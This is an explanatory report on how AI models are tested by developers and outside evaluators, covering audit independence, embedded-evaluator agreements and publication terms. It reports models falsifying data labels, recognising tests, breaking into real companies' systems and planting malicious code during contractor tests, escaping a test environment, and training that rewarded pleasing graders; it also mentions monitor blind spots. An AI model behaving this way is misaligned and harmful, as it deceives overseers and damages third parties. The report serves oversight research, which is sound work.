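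#### What little time can do

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to test OpenAI's Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo declined to treat this result as substantial evidence in either direction. At the two reasoning settings Apollo reported, Astra showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 41.1% and 50.6% of samples.

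OpenAI found such signs in only 9.6% of the tasks based on its employees' work. The two rates come from different tasks and perhaps different ways of counting. Still, a model is probably less suspicious of real tasks, and the developer has far more real tasks to use in tests than anyone else.

Other outside results were mostly similar to the developer's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, scored Astra at 57.8% on its virology troubleshooting test, leaving out questions that Astra refused to answer. OpenAI got 55.78% on SecureBio's questions before adjusting for refusals. Similar results like these don't reveal new flaws, but they give customers a reason to believe the developer's score.

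All of these outside findings reached the public through a document that OpenAI published. Brundage and colleagues warn that outsiders often can't tell whether someone has softened or withheld a bad result. The Astra card includes findings that embarrass OpenAI, which is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't know whether it leaves out others.

### Which harms each side examines

Testers can also miss a flaw because they never look for that type of harm. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) checked 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations for coverage of subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of workers. They also interviewed developers.

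The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial on these subjects, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. But only the developers could authoritatively report where the training data came from, what the training cost or who had moderated the content. In the interviews, developers indicated that such disclosures were a low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

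This study covers only published reports, so a company that tests for bias but publishes nothing would look the same as one that never tests. It also counts the subjects covered, not the flaws found. Still, it suggests that outsiders may contribute most on subjects that developers have little commercial reason to publish on. The Astra and ChatGPT Agent comparisons barely cover those subjects.

Outside testers also have blind spots. Adan and colleagues, citing the same study, report that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among evaluators. For example, the developer in San Francisco and an institute in London could both test a Nairobi bank's AI agent without thinking to try a common local fraud in Kiswahili.

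### What happened with web browsers

Software companies have paid outsiders to report flaws for much longer than AI developers have. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of rewards for flaws in the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox, or roughly $3,000 each.

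Paid outsiders found 28% of the security flaws that were fixed and announced in Chrome, and 24% of those in Firefox. Paying them cost each developer about as much as employing one more security researcher, and brought in many more flaws than one person was likely to find.

The browsers make a better comparison than most of the AI cases because both companies publish nearly all of the relevant code, so outsiders could study almost the same material as staff. Special access therefore can't explain the outsiders' large share of the flaws, although outsiders also far outnumbered either security team. The companies paid outsiders only for flaws they found, and the study did not count the hours spent by people who found nothing.

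The figures also can't show that staff would never have found those flaws. Staff might have found many of them later, but the delay would have given criminals more time to use them.

It is unclear how well the result carries over to AI. Customers of a closed model can't read its code or examine its internals, and even a developer with full access can't find a model's flaws by reading its billions of parameters. Repairs are also less certain than in Chrome, where a faulty line of code stays fixed once Google corrects it. Retraining a model against one jailbreak may leave a slightly different one working. An outsider who finds one flaw in a model may therefore have found a family of related flaws, as happened when Anthropic decided to restructure its classifiers.

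### What each comparison can and cannot show

| Comparison | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Outsiders with deep access found serious flaws, and the developers fixed them | How many of the flaws staff already knew about, or would have found with the same time and tools |
| Tests of Anthropic's classifiers | A safeguard can do well in an automated test and still fail against a determined person | Whether the public does better than staff, since the safeguard and the rules changed between tests |
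| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models | A competitor's tests expose weaknesses in models that their developer has already tested | Which findings were new to the developer, or how a tester with no product to sell would have judged them |
| The two reports on the Hugging Face attack | An outside investigator can add to the explanation of a known failure | Who would have found the problem before the attack |
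| Inside and outside tests of GPT-6 Astra | Different tests can put the same two models in opposite order, and some findings depend on private data | How much of the difference comes from independence, and how much from time, access and the design of the tests |
| Reuel and colleagues on social impacts | Which subjects developers and outsiders publish on | How many flaws either side finds, or what developers test in private |
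| Browser flaws | Paid outsiders can supply about a quarter of the flaws a company fixes when they can read its code | Whether outsiders would do as well with a closed AI model |

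## Does it matter who chooses and pays the tester?

Developers invited most of the outside testers in the comparisons above, and paid some of them. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether this changes what AI testers report. The best evidence comes from other fields. Economists have run experiments on pollution auditors, and medical researchers have compared drug studies by sponsor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

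Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting factories to submit an outside audit every year. Each factory picks and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board. The rules are strict on paper. An audit firm can't work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for a false report.

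Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. This gap was one sign that many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

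The researchers and the pollution board then ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the factories, chosen at random, under the old system. For the others they made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the work and a modest profit.
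3. They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system. About 56% of those readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85% as legal, so they had falsely passed about 29 readings in every 100. For airborne dust, the auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the researchers found 59%.

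The four changes together cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5 in every 100. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher pollution at the factories under the new one, so it's unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the fall. A few extremely high readings under the old system inflate this figure, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the pollution board saves its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. Those penalties include cutting off water or electricity, which the board had done to about 10% of the factories in the year before the study. Truthful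 audits might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

### Choosing and paying are separate powers

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from the central pool. They doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business, no matter who paid them. A factory could also bribe its assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings.

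The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes. When it began, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else could have changed that year.

Letting a developer choose its tester can distort results even when every tester is honest. Five red-teaming firms might charge the same fee but use different attacks and graders, and so report attack success rates of 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7% for the same agent. A developer that knows the firms' habits can hire the first and publish 3%. If someone else picked a firm at random, the result would average 5%. If a central pool paid the firm but the developer still chose it, the developer could still publish 3%. Companies could therefore shop around for a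 lenient auditor, as Brundage and colleagues worry, without anyone being corrupt.

Back-checks would be harder to run on red teams than on pollution auditors, because auditors measure a fixed list of substances, while a red team has to decide which attacks to try. A second team can easily repeat a reported attack to confirm that it works. But if the first team reports no jailbreaks and the second finds one, the first may have been lenient, careless or unlucky.

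Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal that could help, in which the inspector's payer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. Similarly, someone could plant ten flaws in a test copy of an AI agent before the red team starts. A team that reports nine of them has probably searched harder, or reported more honestly, than one that reports three. The bank could plant flaws in its own application, for example by removing a transfer limit, but it would need the developer's help to plant one in the model.

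Independent assignment may well have a smaller effect on AI testing than it had in Gujarat, where auditors were selling reports for less than the measurements cost. AI testing firms have public reputations, and some system cards include results that embarrass the developer. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Still, their method suggests asking whether the fee and the time allowed for any paid test were enough to do the work. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra might not have been enough.

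### Who sponsors drug studies

Drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37). At that rate, if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would too. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

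The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on side effects, and the estimate was too imprecise to be useful (1.37, with a margin of error from 0.64 to 2.93).

The review concludes that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but its comparison cannot prove that sponsorship is the cause. Sponsors were not assigned at random, unlike the auditors in the experiment by Duflo and colleagues. Companies may mostly pay for studies of products they already expect to work, and those studies would have better results even if everyone involved was scrupulous. The sponsored group also includes studies that companies carried out themselves, so the review combines the equivalents of vendor-run and contracted testing.

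Cochrane's findings on method are more useful for judging AI tests. It found no difference between the two groups on most of the standard signs of a badly run study. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83).

A bank that finds nothing wrong with the methods in a system card can't assume that the sponsor had no influence, because the sponsor may have affected which tests took place or how the summary describes them. The bank should give more weight to the detailed results than to the summary, as it would have needed to do with OpenAI's reports on Astra.

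### One contractor and four developers

Irregular, the Israeli start-up that tested Astra's hacking ability, does contract testing for several developers at once. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during its tests. The tests were supposed to run in a closed environment of invented companies. Someone had switched on an internet connection by mistake, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal.

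*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) describes incidents involving the first three developers' models. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left machines running its Claude models open to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no access. The models got into three real organisations' systems, using methods as basic as exploiting weak passwords. One model also uploaded malicious code to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. OpenAI's model broke into a website with the same name as the invented target, and Meta confirmed an incident of its own.

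Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Gemini guessed a password to get into one, which had the same name as an invented company. In the other two cases, Gemini searched the web and found login details that other companies had left in public repositories.

Irregular told the developers in late July. The public found out over the next seven weeks or so.

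| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies during Irregular's tests |
| Late July | Irregular tells the developers about the breaches |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches |
| By 7 August | OpenAI and Meta acknowledge their incidents |
| 7 August | The Record publishes Irregular's refusal to say whether other clients were affected |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three breaches, after the Wall Street Journal reports them |

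By its own later account, Irregular had already told Google about the breaches when it refused to answer The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Its spokesperson said the investigation was still going on. Neither company has said whether a contract stopped Irregular from naming Google. Irregular also had its own reason to keep quiet, because it was at least partly responsible for the faulty environment.

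The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt it did not have to disclose the breaches publicly. According to Antena 3, Google's reason was that the models had done no damage to the companies. Google notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew. This informed those with the most urgent need to know, but it left everyone else with a misleading picture of the other incidents.

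In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) explains that the common cause matters because one faulty test environment suggests that the developers should supervise their supplier better, whereas four developers losing control of four models would suggest that the models had become dangerously capable. Irregular's spokesperson made a similar point to Martin, saying that no model had escaped from its test environment and that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action".

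This explanation doesn't fully account for the models' behaviour. Google says that Gemini stopped in each case once it detected that it had reached a real company. Anthropic wrote that its model went to "extensive lengths" to attack the Python library. If both accounts are right, the two models behaved quite differently after the same mistake by Irregular, which could matter to customers choosing between them. But the tasks may also have differed, and each account comes from the model's developer. Irregular had tested all four developers' models and was best placed to compare them, but each developer announced its own part separately, so readers got no such comparison.

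Sharing a contractor has advantages too. A firm with four large clients can risk annoying one of them more easily than a firm with a single client can. The shared firm can also notice a problem that affects several developers. But its mistakes affect all of them. If the four developers had used four different firms, one faulty environment would probably have affected only one of them.

Irregular failed to keep the models away from real systems, but that is not evidence that its findings were biased. Nobody has shown that it hid flaws in a client's model or scored one too generously. The incidents also do not show that vendor-run tests are safer. Martin reports that the Hugging Face attack, which some reports have connected with Irregular, was separate, and that in that case OpenAI's models really did break out of their test environment.

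### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September, the day Google confirmed its breaches, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment, which is roughly whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. They will have access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff.

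An embedded team could follow a model for months instead of a few days, which could remove one of the main weaknesses of outside testing. But Accenture is still a contracted tester, because Anthropic chose and pays it.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Neither appears to have published the fee Anthropic pays Accenture, which may be much smaller than Anthropic's total investment. Even if the whole $1 billion went to Accenture, the fee would average $200 million a year. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) reports that Accenture's revenue for a single quarter was $18.72 billion, so the fee would be only about 0.3% of its yearly revenue. Accenture could easily survive losing it, but the loss might be harder for Faculty, which Accenture bought in March 2026.

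Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a bigger conflict of interest. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. TechInformed reported that these staff would include engineers who build Claude into clients' systems. Accenture also agreed to give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to tens of thousands of its developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture's Claude Code deployment is the largest of any Anthropic customer.

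If Faculty found a serious flaw in a new Claude model, publishing it could delay projects that Accenture's consultants had already sold. The connection with Anthropic also seems to matter to investors. Accenture's shares rose 6.65% around the announcement, according to ABC Money. That is a large rise for a contract worth at most 0.3% of revenue, although a share price can move for many reasons in a day.

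Accenture has an incentive to look for flaws because it installs AI systems for businesses and governments, and could lose clients if one failed badly. This gives it a good reason to want Anthropic to fix a flaw, but a weaker reason to want the public to hear about it.

Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. The new evaluator agreement isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will evaluate other developers too. If OpenAI becomes one of them, Accenture will have the same conflict of interest with OpenAI.

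Anthropic has acknowledged the weakness in how it pays for the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that it will fund Accenture directly for now because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had proposed this in June. Until such a system exists, Anthropic plans to use several evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

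Several evaluators could provide a rough version of Gujarat's back-checks. If Accenture and an evaluator that Anthropic doesn't pay both examined the same model, readers could see whether only the one Anthropic doesn't pay reported a problem. The comparison would work only if both could publish their findings. Anthropic would also have chosen both evaluators, whereas the factories in the experiment had no say in the choice.

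### METR and its critics

METR is one of the organisations Anthropic is talking to about testing parts of embedded evaluation. METR would use its own money, so it couldn't lose a fee by writing a critical report, but it would still rely on Anthropic for access.

Critics question whether this is enough to make METR independent. The Straits Times reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, object to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR reportedly replied that it doesn't accept money from AI companies or their executives.

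That reply answers a different objection. Someone who owns part of Anthropic can donate to METR without being an Anthropic executive, and friendships between the two organisations' staff involve no money. An evaluator with such ties might be lenient towards Anthropic or unusually hard on its competitors. But the objection, as reported, includes no example of a finding that the ties affected. METR could answer the objection better by publishing its main donors' stakes in AI companies and keeping staff with close ties to a developer off that developer's evaluation. Others could check whether METR rates Anthropic's models more favourably than other testers do.

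A complete ban on personal ties would be difficult in such a small field, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with those who build them. There is also better evidence that METR depends on good relations with developers, which it has acknowledged, and that concern applies to every company it studies, including Anthropic's rivals.

### What each arrangement leaves in place

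| Arrangement | Dependence it removes or reduces | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor with several clients, such as Irregular | Reliance on one developer's fees | Each client still chooses and pays the tester |
| Embedded contractor, such as Accenture's Faculty | Reliance on short visits and limited access | The developer chooses and pays the tester, which may have other business with it |
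| Nonprofit with its own funding, such as METR | Reliance on developers' fees | The tester needs an invitation and access, and may have ties through donors and staff |
| Random assignment and a central pool, as in Gujarat | The audited company's choice of tester and control over its pay | The tester depends on whoever runs the pool |

A pool takes time to set up, but developers could give up their choice of tester much sooner. A developer could agree on a fixed fee with several qualified firms, pay it whatever the result, and let someone else pick one at random for each model. The developer would still pay for the test, but it couldn't choose the most lenient firm, and a harsh report wouldn't reduce a firm's chance of being picked again. Nobody appears to have tested this half of the Gujarat reform on its own, so its effect is uncertain.

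The bank also wants its agent to pass, so it could do the same when it hires its own security firm. If a test costs $50,000, having a second firm repeat a random fifth of it might add about $10,000. The bank should tell the first firm about the check before testing starts, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but not which fifth the second firm will repeat.

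## Who decides what outside testers may see and publish?

A developer that invites outside testers decides which models, records and staff they have access to, and usually has some say over what they publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated terms for access and publication with several evaluators, and some of those terms became public.

### Levels of access

Anyone can sign up for the public product. A tester at this level attacks the model, its filters and its tools together, as a criminal would, and can find jailbreaks, prompt injections and faults in the application. But she often can't tell which part stopped an attack. If the bank's agent refuses a request, the refusal may have come from the model or from a filter, so she could miss a weak model behind a good filter.

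A tester with an unreleased version, or one without its usual filters, can measure what the model itself is able to do. If the developer also shares the model's written reasoning, the tester may notice it doing badly on purpose. Some outsiders have had early versions for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the practice to the launch of GPT-4. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company reported that its assessors had received both early checkpoints of o3 and the final candidates for release. (A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.)

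To learn much about how a model came to behave as it does, a tester needs a series of checkpoints, the training data and the record of what the training rewarded, not just a single copy of the model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. As training went on, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions. A tester with only the finished model could not have seen that trend.

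Monitoring logs record what models did when the developer's staff used them. They can show harmful actions that no test provoked and places where a model ran without a monitor. Staff can also describe things nobody wrote down, such as an alert a team ignored because a launch was near.

| Access | Flaws a tester can find | Flaws likely to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, application faults | Weaknesses behind a working filter |
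| Unreleased model, with fewer safeguards and its reasoning | Dangerous abilities, deliberate underperformance | Faults in the training that produced the behaviour |
| Checkpoints, training data and rewards | Training that rewards cheating or concealment | Behaviour that appears only in real work |
| Monitoring logs | Harmful actions in internal use, gaps in monitoring | Events that no system recorded |
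| Staff and internal messages | Ignored warnings, broken procedures | Problems that staff haven't noticed or won't discuss |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model in internal use might also sabotage its successor long before customers see either one. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The point about timing is still hard to dispute, since a test that begins after an accident can't prevent it.

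### Short visits

Good access is of limited use to testers who have little time. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR complained that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than the earlier o1, and expected that the models would have performed better with more testing effort. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

A short test is most likely to miss rare behaviour. In Apollo's three-day test of GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 500 runs, Apollo would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo could automate the runs, so three days were enough to catch the behaviour. Automation helps less with working out why a model did something, because a person has to read the record, form a theory and design another test.

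The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was planned as a two-day visit, but METR and Redwood Research noticed gaps in the data and went back twice, for six days in all. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so findings from the first two days would have been based on incomplete records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

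### The talks over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

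The two people said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The two sides were discussing whether the developer's employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to ban anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would make comparisons harder, because one team could no longer examine two developers' models side by side.

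Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. It isn't clear which rule applies to Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work.

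OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. How much an evaluator can publish therefore depends on what counts as confidential. In earlier contract excerpts, OpenAI classed results from unreleased models as confidential, and a definition that broad would let the company remove most of what an embedded evaluator finds. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

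Developers do face a real difficulty when a serious flaw is also a detail of a monitor's design. For example, an evaluator might discover that a monitor checks only the first hour of an agent's work. Publishing that flaw before the developer fixes it would help anyone who wanted to evade the monitor. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

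Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, said evaluators know that they give something up in return for privileged access. The Hugging Face report supports her point. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by the findings. But they admitted that some of their choices reflected a worry that a harsher report might deter developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident.

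More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September asking for evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026

Six weeks after the talks that Reuters described, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each assessor gets the resources that it and OpenAI agree its task requires.

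Apollo has published the most detailed terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
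3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo plans one public report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, lists what Apollo will get, including relevant code, datasets, the written reasoning and rewards from training runs, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

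Because the access covers only particular models and periods, testers can't prove the third claim, though a single confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A clean report on that part would provide little evidence about the rest of the run, let alone OpenAI's other models.

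OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the reports, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and readers' ability to check it. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work.

The other three assessors have different tasks and terms.

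| Assessor | Task | Access made public | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Covert subversion by models | Code, data, checkpoints, approved staff | Agreed models and periods |
| Goodfire | Watching training runs and correcting bad behaviour | "Deep access", with no details | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records for that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
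| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | Nothing outside the approved list |

Within its assigned run, METR can set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed to a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, because the project's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, one of the four assessors came close to being in Promptfoo's position.

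### What employees may tell an assessor

Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it in a formal statement. Apollo could also look for the gap in the monitoring logs, provided the logs for that weekend fell within the agreed period. If OpenAI refused and Apollo didn't have access to the logs, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to attest and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

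Such a rule is reasonable because people misremember things, and an engineer who knows that her casual remarks could appear in a public report may stop making them. A formal statement also gives readers someone to hold responsible if it proves false. But the rule lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears about a problem that its employees remember but no one wrote down.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on the list who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. An employee outside the list therefore can't discuss a concern with Apollo in detail without OpenAI finding out.

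Employees have a recent reason to be cautious about talking to outside evaluators. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired around the start of October linked their dismissals to such contact, though OpenAI maintains that their breaches of its rules went beyond it. An approved list should make the rules clearer for the people on it, who have permission to talk, but it may make everyone else less willing to talk.

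### Is this the access of an employee?

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the November agreements fall well short of this. As she reads them, only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values conversations with staff because outsiders can learn from them what they failed to ask about.

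Transluce has said that its pilot did not offer employee-level access. Apollo called the agreement an ambitious first step, according to UA.News, but also considered the terms below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor. Mowshowitz is glad that the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but concludes that the assessments don't fulfil the pledge. He notes that OpenAI's post presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's promise.

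Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, defended the access, saying it was deep and covered the tools and models most important for judging the company's safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

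Altman's phrase is vague, since even an employee presumably can't open every file in the company. METR's October proposal is easier to apply. METR asked for the access to code and infrastructure, including training code, that an employee studying similar questions would typically have. An OpenAI researcher investigating subversion could presumably look at a second training run to answer a question about the first, and ask a colleague about it without checking a list. The agreements do not meet the pledge by that standard. OpenAI doesn't really claim in its replies that they do, since it defends the access as relevant and likely to grow.

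### Testers without an agreement

The customer who moved $490 at a time out of her bank account had no contract, so nobody could redact her findings. But developers' terms of service typically forbid users to get around safeguards, which is what a jailbreak does. OpenAI also runs a system that bans suspicious accounts, which it switched off for UK AISI's testers but would not switch off for a tester it doesn't know. A banned researcher can't repeat her attack or check whether a fix worked, and she loses whatever else she used the account for.

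She might also face legal action, because hacking laws often prohibit access that a system's owner hasn't authorised. A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against researchers who follow certain rules. The rules might require her to use only her own account, leave other people's data alone and allow time for a fix before she publishes. A developer that promises not to sue can still ban her, so a full safe harbour would also protect her account.

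Such a promise binds only whoever makes it. The customer would need one from the developer to cover attacks on the model and another from the bank to cover attacks on its transfer rules, and neither could prevent a public prosecutor from bringing charges. The developer also has to distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers once they are caught. One way is to require a prompt report, which a criminal is unlikely to send.

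Reporting a flaw is harder than it should be. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Google's programme accepts only three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, nine allow public disclosure but only three, including Anthropic's, let the reporter stay anonymous. Google's system and OpenAI's two don't allow anonymity.

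Reporting some flaws can put researchers at legal risk. A researcher who finds that a model can produce sexual images of children may commit a crime by keeping the evidence, whatever her intentions. Only one of the 12 systems offers guidance on this.

Longpre and colleagues propose a common form, FLARE-AI, to solve several of these problems. A reporter first classifies what she has found, and her answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory. The software produces a standard, machine-readable report, which she can download and send herself or have the system send to several developers, coordinating bodies and public registries. She can report anonymously. Without a common form, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to contact each company separately. The bank's customer could use one form to notify both the bank and the developer,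 which might discover that other banks have the same gap.

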